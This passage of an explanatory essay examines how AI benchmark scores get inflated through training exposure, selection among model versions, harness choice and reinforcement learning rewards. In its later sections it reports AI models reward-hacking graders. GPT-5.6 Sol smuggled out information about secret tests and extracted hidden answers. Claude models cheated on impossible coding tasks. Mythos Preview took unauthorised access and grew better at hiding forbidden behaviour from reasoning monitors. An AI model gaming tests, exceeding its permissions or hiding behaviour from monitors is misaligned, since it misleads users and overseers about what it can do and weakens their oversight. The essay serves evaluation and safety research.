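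The score still had some value after the disclosure. The 100 test puzzles were not in the public set, so o3 had to solve new puzzles, though of a familiar type. OpenAI staff pointed out that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data. That is weak reassurance, because a few hundred puzzles would be a tiny fraction of any large model's data and could still teach it the format.

In April 2025 the company released a different o3, which it said was not trained directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% and 53% on the unpublished puzzles, depending on how long the model could reason. The drop from 75.7% does not measure the effect of the training, because the released model had a different design, less computing available and further training for use as a product. ARC Prize also thought that some indirect exposure was likely.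 Measuring the effect would require comparing the same model trained with and without the puzzles.

The April post also describes the exposure more loosely, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". That could include the 400 public evaluation puzzles, on which o3 had scored 82.8%. If OpenAI had trained on those, the 82.8% would show very little, though the result on the unpublished puzzles would still be informative. A developer's statement therefore has to name the exact set of puzzles used in training.

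### FrontierMath and access to the answers

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best earlier model had solved 2.0% of them. In December OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25.2%. OpenAI used the result in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

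According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people generally believed that the questions and answers were private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. The post disclosed that many contributors had not known who was paying for the benchmark. Epoch AI had named OpenAI as a funder around the time of the o3 announcement, after getting the company's permission, but had not explained what OpenAI could see.

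It did so in January 2025, after the post appeared. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing and would give to OpenAI without solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, admitted that not being more open was a mistake. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported on 19 January that he also said OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems.

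Before January, a reader could reasonably treat 25.2% as a result on problems that OpenAI had never seen. Afterwards, readers knew that OpenAI had most of the problems and answers and had promised not to train on them. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but confidence in the score now depended on an unwritten promise. That promise, as reported, covered only training. OpenAI may still have used the problems to choose between versions of the model, as the LessWrong post suggested from second-hand information.

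The 50 withheld solutions allow only a coarse check. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems could easily fall anywhere from 13% to 37% by chance. The check could therefore detect a large effect of exposure, but not a rise of five points.

### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked. In each task, the model gets a description of a fault in a public software project and writes a fix, and hidden tests are used to check whether the fix works. Companies routinely quoted the score when they released a model, and the best result rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

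On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details that a model could know only from training. A second model graded each reply from "none" to "strong", and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash could recite both when given only a task's identification number.

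The audit also found badly designed tests. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its older model o3 had not solved consistently, and judged 59.4% of them (about 82) extremely difficult or impossible because of faults in the tests or descriptions. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. A model that had seen the original fix would know the name, so exposure helps most on these tasks. If a model that had not seen the fixes failed all 82, it could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best published result.

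Before OpenAI's disclosure, users could read a six-point rise as an improvement in programming skill. Afterwards, they had reason to think that some of it came from exposure, but they could not tell how much, because OpenAI gave examples but no count. OpenAI also did not describe any search of its own training data, even for GPT-5.2. The disclosure is therefore an inference from how the models behave, which any outsider with access to them could have attempted.

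A later study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), estimated exposure by giving each model a task's identification number and a few pieces of its description, but no code or tests. It sorted what the model recalled into four grades, from nothing useful, through the names of affected files and the idea behind the fix, to the actual changed lines or tests. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled the fix or test itself on more than 18%. The second figure is more reliable, since a good programmer might guess the right file from the description of a fault.

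OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder cases of exposure and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI has since withdrawn that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because it estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A record showing no training exposure would not have revealed those faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

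### If every public test is exposed

A form that asked only for a "yes" or "no" on training exposure would tell readers little. Large models train on much of the public web, so any public benchmark is probably in the training data somewhere, and every company would report possible exposure for every score. A developer might make this objection to any statement of training exposure, but it is weaker against a form that asks for more detail.

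But the degree of exposure varies widely. In the DCLM-baseline collection, 40% of SQuAD and none of GPQA counted as dirty. A model whose data ends before a benchmark appears cannot have trained on the published version. Leaks can also be partial. In the January 2025 crawl, 30% of the matches that Xu and colleagues found contained the question without its answer. Even material that only resembles a test can help, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out, but it is unlikely to help as much as the answer does.

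A number lets the reader work out how bad things could be. Suppose a model scores S on a benchmark, and a fraction x of the tasks were in its training data. In the worst case it solved all of those from memory, and its success rate on the remaining tasks was:

(S − x) / (1 − x)

If a model scores 80% and 2% of the tasks were in its training data, its success rate on the other tasks is at least 79.6%, so the reader can ignore the exposure. At 18% exposure, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks for which models could recall the fix or the test, that rate is at least 75.6%. At 65%, it could be as low as 43%. Developers in all three cases would have to answer "yes" if asked whether the benchmark was in the training data.

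The calculation assumes that the developer found all the exposed tasks, which no current search can guarantee. A developer that reports 2% exposure from a word search should name the method so that readers can allow for paraphrases the search missed.

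## Selection exposure: when the score chose the model

A developer can keep every benchmark question out of a model's training data and still publish a score that is too high. It may use the benchmark to choose between model versions, prompts, tool sets or reasoning limits, and then report only its best results. Each choice lets the developer pick a favourable number, much as a climate modeller can stop tuning once the simulated warming looks right.

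### The best of 27 versions

Suppose that a model would answer 60% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and that a benchmark contains 500 of them. The score on those 500 will differ from 60% by chance. The typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and a single score is as likely to be too low as too high. If a developer tests 27 versions, each with a true success rate of 60% and independent chance errors, the highest score will on average be about 2 standard errors above the true rate, or about 64.4%. On new questions, the winning version would average 60%. The same would happen if the developer tried 27 equally good prompts on one model.

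It is unrealistic to assume independent errors, because all 27 versions answer the same 500 questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises and no version gains an advantage. Versions of one model also tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors were independent, two versions would disagree on about 240 of the 500 questions, with one right and the other wrong, but closely related versions might disagree on only 48. Chance can then separate their scores only through those 48 questions, which reduces the expected overstatement from 4.4 points to 2.0.

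| Equally good versions compared | Expected overstatement if pairs disagree on 240 questions | Expected overstatement if pairs disagree on 48 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions, so a reader needs only a rough count. How similar the versions are matters at least as much. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, a 2019 study of image classifiers, found that the models of the time were highly similar, which could partly explain why test sets stay useful for so long.

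Real versions are seldom equally good, and finding the best one is a sensible reason to run a benchmark. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the real gain from the luck. When the developer chooses with test questions that it has not used before:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the versions' measured scores, κ is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best score exceeds the average (about 2 for 27 versions), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If real differences and chance each have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, σ is 3.1 and h² is 0.5. The best of 27 versions then appears 6.2 points better than the average, of which 3.1 points are real improvement and 3.1 are luck that inflates its score.

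Even a single candidate can produce an inflated score if the developer keeps it only when the score goes up. Suppose a change to the model lowers its true score by 2.2 points, and the comparison has a standard error of the same size. The change will usually look harmful, and the developer will drop it. About one time in six it will look like an improvement, and in those cases the developer will measure an average gain of about 1.2 points, which is 3.4 points better than the true effect.

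Testing the chosen version on new questions removes this overstatement. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when a developer searches for the best prompt or program. After the search ends, a separate pool of questions is repeatedly split in two, with one part used to choose among the surviving candidates and the other to score the choice. The developer then reports the average score and how much searching it did. In the paper's experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one. However, scoring on fewer questions is less precise. If a developer held back 250 of its 500 questions for the final score, the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.1 points.

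### Records on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard also selects, because it puts the highest score at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries from late February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. To estimate how much luck contributed, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high.

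If all 173 entries had been equally good, with independent errors, the overstatement would have been nearly 5 points. It was only 0.9 points because most entries were not close to the top and all of them attempted the same tasks. Even so, seven of the top score's 13 rises during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. On another benchmark with only 50 tasks, the estimated overstatement of the top score was 3.86 points.

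The error comes from the small number of tasks, so keeping them secret would not help. A longer test would reduce the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. No single developer could disclose this kind of selection, because it depends on everybody's entries, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues want leaderboards to publish the correction beside the ranking.

### Using the same test for years

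Developers usually test a version, look at its score, change the model and test again. Other developers read the results and build on them. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and in the worst case it biases scores more than picking the best of many versions does.

Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions and sees only the score of each set, which is always close to 50%. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer across the 100 sets for each question. The combined answers will score about 64%, whereas the best of the original sets would score about 56%. The gain comes from information about the answer key that the scores reveal, so on new questions the method is still right only half the time.

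Two proposals from 2015 aimed to prevent this. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout", a program that controls the researcher's access to the test data. When the researcher asks how a model did, the program compares the model's results on the training and test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. This reveals little about individual test questions, so the researcher can reuse the test many more times.

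*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, proposes a simpler method. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as a leaderboard that records the best result so far and changes it only when a new model beats it by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old number, so someone who submits random answers sees the same number almost every time and learns very little.

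Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to explain why ordinary reuse often does little harm. Researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best in effect follow the Ladder's rule, because they ignore most of the small differences that an attacker would exploit. The number of test questions they need then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If they react to every score, it can grow with the square root, so a hundred times as many submissions can require ten times as many questions.

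Evidence from before large language models was mostly reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports that when researchers built new versions of well-known image tests, accuracy shifted but models' relative progress largely held. A review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle found little sign of severe overfitting.

Language-model benchmarks may be more vulnerable because many combine several tasks. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Hardt has argued that rankings on these benchmarks are much less stable, and that adding weak models can change the order of the others. Allouah and Duchi argue mathematically that when users can weight tasks, safety and cost differently, a new model has many ways to be the best at something. More submissions then produce useful feedback, which weakens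 the Ladder's protection. They confirmed this with deliberate attacks on real benchmarks, but do not claim that ordinary development has the same effect.

Scores can also be inflated without changing how models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions and found almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997. That study concerns training exposure, but the distinction between rank and score also applies to selection exposure. A customer choosing between two models needs the order to be right, while one who must know whether a model succeeds 60% or 64% of the time needs an accurate score. Even the order is reliable only if developers search about equally hard for high-scoring models.

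### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site has no fixed questions that could leak into training data. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of votes against it. Companies advertise high positions on this leaderboard.

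In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on LMArena. LMArena later described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Willison also quoted Meta's launch announcement, which reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

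The version of Maverick that Meta released to the public was different from the experimental one. LMArena ranked the public version below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social-media post that put it in 32nd place. A fall that large is very unlikely to be luck. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but its score was no guide to the model that people could download. Meta had used the word "experimental", but many readers still assumed the two were the same.

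Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, describes him as highly critical of Meta's AI operation, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account fits what happened on the Arena.

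Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the launch, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories none. The researchers identified these unreleased models from samples of live comparisons they collected between January and March 2025, and separately analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. A company could test all its versions and publish only the score of the one it released. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

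Their estimates of the benefit vary. They simulated a company that tests several versions of differing quality and keeps the best, and they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They also ran two experiments on the Arena itself. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

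LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It argues that the identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is within the noise. The simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ, and they did not take that figure from Arena data. When LMArena simulated 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the top-scoring one gained only about 11 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51.6% against an equally good model. The gain also disappears as new visitors vote on the released version. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that a benchmark is supposed to help pick better versions, and that selection is an error only when it picks a version that scored well by luck.

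LMArena is right that luck explains only a small part of the simulated 100-point gain. If a margin of ±20 points is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high by luck. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is lower, but it assumes more votes. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between versions.

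Those differences still matter to leaderboard readers. A company that has tried 27 versions on the Arena's voters has had 27 chances to learn what they like, compared with one for a company that submits a single model. The winning version may please these voters more without being better at much else, and the Llama 4 episode suggests how much a model's appeal to voters can differ from its other abilities. LMArena replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues believed that only some developers knew this.

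Willison thought LMArena's first reply did not address the most interesting point, that companies could submit dozens of models and withdraw the weaker ones without publishing their scores. LMArena has since promised to label a score "provisional" if a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for a lucky score, and readers would learn from the label that the company had tested many versions, but not how many or how the others scored. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, perhaps three at a time.

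### One model, two scores

A developer can also choose the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game and sends the model's moves back to the game. It also determines what information from earlier moves is available to the model.

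In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the new model's scores on two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in its memory. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

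| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model could therefore have a score of 17.5%, 62.7% or 99.9%, all accurate. The 99.9% is the highest of six results on its harness, but the lowest was 96.7%, so picking the highest matters far less than the choice of harness.

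OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model saturates the benchmark "with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with the 7.8% scored by the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness alone is large enough to show that Astra was much better.

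OpenAI had a reasonable case for the other harness. In July it had investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Customers already had both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores with labels.

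The investigation began because the score was surprisingly low. Developers have less reason to look for a fault in the test when a score is surprisingly high, so their corrections will tend to raise scores even if each one is justified. Readers can allow for this only if the developer reports the original score and setup along with the new ones.

### The results that a developer leaves out

Companies typically announce a new model with results on specialised benchmarks, and *GardenBench* (2026) notes that this lets them publish the strong results and withhold the weak ones. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the developer compares them on 20 benchmarks. If each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.1. The new model will appear to win on about 10 benchmarks, by 2.5 points on average. An announcement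 that listed only those 10 would show a consistent improvement where there was none.

It is not clear how often this happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing many benchmarks on one scale and tests whether models look stronger on benchmarks that laboratories are likely to optimise for than on others. It found no statistically significant difference, but it compared only 9 benchmarks of one kind with 10 of the other and could not measure the effect of optimisation directly, so it does not rule out a moderate effect.

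A developer could remove the suspicion by publishing its list of benchmarks before it has any scores, since readers would then notice a missing score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends something similar for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge: developers would announce in advance what sort of results would indicate a substantial increase in risk.

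For each score it publishes, the developer should state how many versions, prompts and settings it tried on that benchmark, which benchmark it used to choose between them, and the exact version and setup that produced the score. It should also list the benchmarks it ran but left out of the announcement. If a developer reports that it scored 27 saved copies of a model on a 500-question test and released the highest-scoring one, the reader can take 2 to 4 points off the score. If it chose the copy using an unrelated benchmark, the reader doesn't need to take anything off for selection.

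Developers can report how many versions they scored more reliably than why they chose one. Many score every saved version automatically, and the staff who pick the final one may have seen all the results without consciously relying on any of them. Nobody can say exactly how much the scores influenced them, but the evaluation logs record how many versions the developer scored and when.

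## Reward exposure: when the score was what the model was trained to raise

Reinforcement learning changes a model in whatever direction earns more reward, whereas picking the best of several versions only selects among models that already exist. If the reward comes from a cited metric or something close to it, the developer has trained the model to raise the number that the developer then publishes as evidence. The nearest parallel in climate modelling is the Hamburg team's retuning to match past warming. That team changed a few settings by hand and looked at the result each time, while reinforcement learning adjusts billions of weights automatically.

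### How an automatic grader changes a model

The developer first builds environments, each with a task, a workspace where the model can act, and a grader. OpenAI describes programming environments in which the model must make a partly written software project pass all its tests. The model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as opening or editing a file, and at the end the grader runs the tests. For tasks that a program cannot mark, the grader may be another language model with marking instructions.

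The model attempts each task several times, and the attempts differ because it chooses each piece of text partly at random. The grader gives every attempt a reward, say 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. An algorithm then changes the weights. In simplified form:

change in weights = step size × sum over attempts of [(reward − average reward) × direction]

The direction is the change in the weights that would make a given attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The passing attempts get a multiplier of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the passing attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the failing ones. The developer runs this cycle over a very large number of attempts.

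A real gain in score can still mislead readers. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) discuss the concern that such training sometimes raises a model's score on one try but not its chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. For example, a model that solves a type of problem one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. If training raises its success rate on a single try to 60%, the published score rises by 50 points, even though the model could already solve these problems. The gain helps a customer who asks only once, but readers would be wrong to conclude from it that the model can now solve harder problems.

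### How close the reward was to the metric

A "yes" to the question of reward exposure could mean very different things. The table uses SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, as an example.

| What the reward shared with the metric | Example | What could raise the score besides skill |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks | The model earns reward by fixing the SWE-bench faults themselves | Learned answers to those tasks, and faults in the grader |
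| The same grader on new tasks | SWE-bench's marking program checks repairs to other projects | Faults in the grader |
| The same task format | The model repairs other projects, and a different program marks the work | Familiarity with how such tasks are set |
| The same skill | The model earns reward for other kinds of programming | Very little, since this is how a model learns to program |

If training used the benchmark's own tasks, a high score is almost no evidence of how the model would do on others. If training shared only the benchmark's grader, the model still has to deal with unfamiliar tasks, but a fault in the marking can help it on all of them. This is a particular danger when the grader is a language model. The model being trained could learn to state wrong answers so confidently that the grader accepts them, which would also raise its published score.

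Training on tasks that share only the test's format is a milder form of exposure, though it may still have a large effect on the score when the format is unusual, as with the ARC puzzles. Training on tasks that share only the tested skill should not count against a score.

The boundaries are not always clear. SWE-Gym's training tasks have the same format as SWE-bench's, and a developer that graded them with SWE-bench's program would also be using the same grader. Developers therefore need to describe the tasks and the grader separately.

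Anthropic published a statement of this kind in its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. It says it built no copies or near-copies of its tests for harmful behaviour for use in training. After early versions of the model misbehaved in internal use, for instance by gaining access that nobody had given them, Anthropic added training environments that penalised this. It designed these environments to differ from its tests and did not check them against the test results while building them. It also says it keeps its main monitoring and auditing methods out of training so that they can serve as a final test.

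Anthropic admits to some indirect influence, because it sometimes changes the training after its monitoring finds a problem. Its statement covers only tests of behaviour, but readers of a programming score would want the same information about that benchmark.

### Why reward has the strongest effect

A simple calculation shows how reward can make a rare trick more common. Suppose a model attempting a task may solve it, exploit a fault in the grader, or fail. The grader rewards the first two outcomes equally, and each round of training doubles the odds of a rewarded attempt relative to a failed one.

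| | Solves the task | Exploits the grader | Fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, before training | 60% | 1% | 39% | 61% |
| Easy task, after ten rounds | 98% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard task, before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Hard task, after ten rounds | 8% | 84% | 8% | 92% |

On the easy task the trick hardly matters, because proper solutions were 60 times as common from the start. On the hard task the trick was ten times as common as a solution, and training makes both far more common without changing that ratio. On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the trained model would score 96% but solve only 53% of the tasks. Real training is more complicated and can teach a model new ways to solve a task, but the reward alone does not favor a solution over a trick.

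Selection has a much smaller effect, 2 to 4 points in the earlier example of 27 equally good versions. Training text that contains the answers can raise a score by more, but mostly on the tasks whose answers it contains. A trick that the model learned through reward can work on every task whose grader has the same weakness, including tasks written after training ended, so keeping a benchmark secret does not protect it from such tricks.

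### Passing the grader without doing the task

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward gave no way to tell them apart.

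Language models learn similar shortcuts. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had found two reward hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning and actions was very good at flagging its attempts to get around the tests.

Anthropic checks its environments for such weaknesses before training. It found and fixed many before training Mythos Preview, but some got through. It also monitors the training itself, and tested an important part of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitoring caught about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them as severe problems. It did not reliably catch a model that completed only the part of a task the grader would check, or one that persuaded the grader with a confident wrong answer. These gaps are awkward because both kinds of hack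 can look like ordinary work.

Tasks that nobody can solve properly give a more direct measurement, since any pass must come from cheating. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a third-party summary and so weaker evidence than Anthropic's own document, Opus 4.7 and the earlier Opus 4.6 each tried to cheat on 45% of such coding tasks. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rate fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. If the figures are right, how the two models compare depends on the instructions, so a cheating rate means little without their wording.

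The habit can also spread beyond the environments where the model learned it. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes an unfinished experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained an early copy of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. When a situation involved a reward or a grader, the model more often did whatever would maximise its result, including in ways its training had not covered. It still sometimes declined to cheat, and it seemed to behave well when nothing suggested a grader.

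### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An outside evaluation gives the clearest example of how cheating affects a cited metric. METR (2026), a nonprofit research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

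METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

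| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

All three figures are difficult to interpret. METR's usual rule may underestimate the model, because an attempt that ended in cheating might have succeeded properly if the model had found no shortcut. Leaving out those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as a kind of programming skill. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on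 the long-term trend in AI progress.

METR did not show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, and it notes that task wording and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But a record of reward exposure has to cover more than the metric's own tasks, because a model that learned to look for hidden tests in one set of environments could do the same on METR's tasks, even if its developer had never used them in training. If OpenAI truthfully stated that it gave no reward for METR's tasks, readers would still need to know how METR had counted the cheating.

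### When graders read the model's reasoning

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use this text as evidence of how a model behaves, as OpenAI did when it looked for reward hacks. OpenAI has also released a set of tests to measure how informative the text is, and a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and passes 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72.

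This metric can lose its meaning if the developer rewards it. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning and gives a lower reward whenever it mentions cheating. The model can get a higher reward by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the reasoning looks cleaner either way. If a model cheats in 10% of its attempts and its reasoning reveals four out of five of those cases, an attempt with clean reasoning has about a 2% chance of containing cheating. If, after training, it still cheats as often but its reasoning reveals only one in five cases, the chance rises to about 8%, close to the 10% a reader would assume without monitoring.

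Developers have therefore said that they keep graders away from the reasoning. In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. In its June 2026 post, METR listed the same restraint among OpenAI's good safety practices. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that some of their graders had seen the reasoning by accident.

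| Disclosure | Model | Share of reinforcement learning episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
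| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The two figures for Mythos Preview may measure different things. In April, Anthropic reported the share of episodes in which an error let the reward program see the reasoning. In August, as thezvi quotes it, the company estimated the share of episodes with such a leak that it had trained on. Anthropic also wrote that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them, so thezvi is probably right to treat the August figures as lower bounds.

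Anthropic's conclusions also changed. In April it said that the error had occurred in environments for operating a computer's screen, office work, and some science and mathematics tasks. It was unsure of the effect but thought the error might have improved the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. By August, according to thezvi, it believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another commentary on the August report, adds that the model was noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from a monitor that could read its reasoning. Mythos Preview had the highest exposure of the listed models, which fits this explanation. But it was also much more capable than earlier Claude models, which might have made it better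 at hiding things anyway.

OpenAI built a system to scan past training runs and discovered that it had accidentally given a grader access to models' reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that saw OpenAI's analysis before publication, reports that this access had no easily measurable effect on the rewards. The score for how informative the reasoning was also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that score unaffected. It concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

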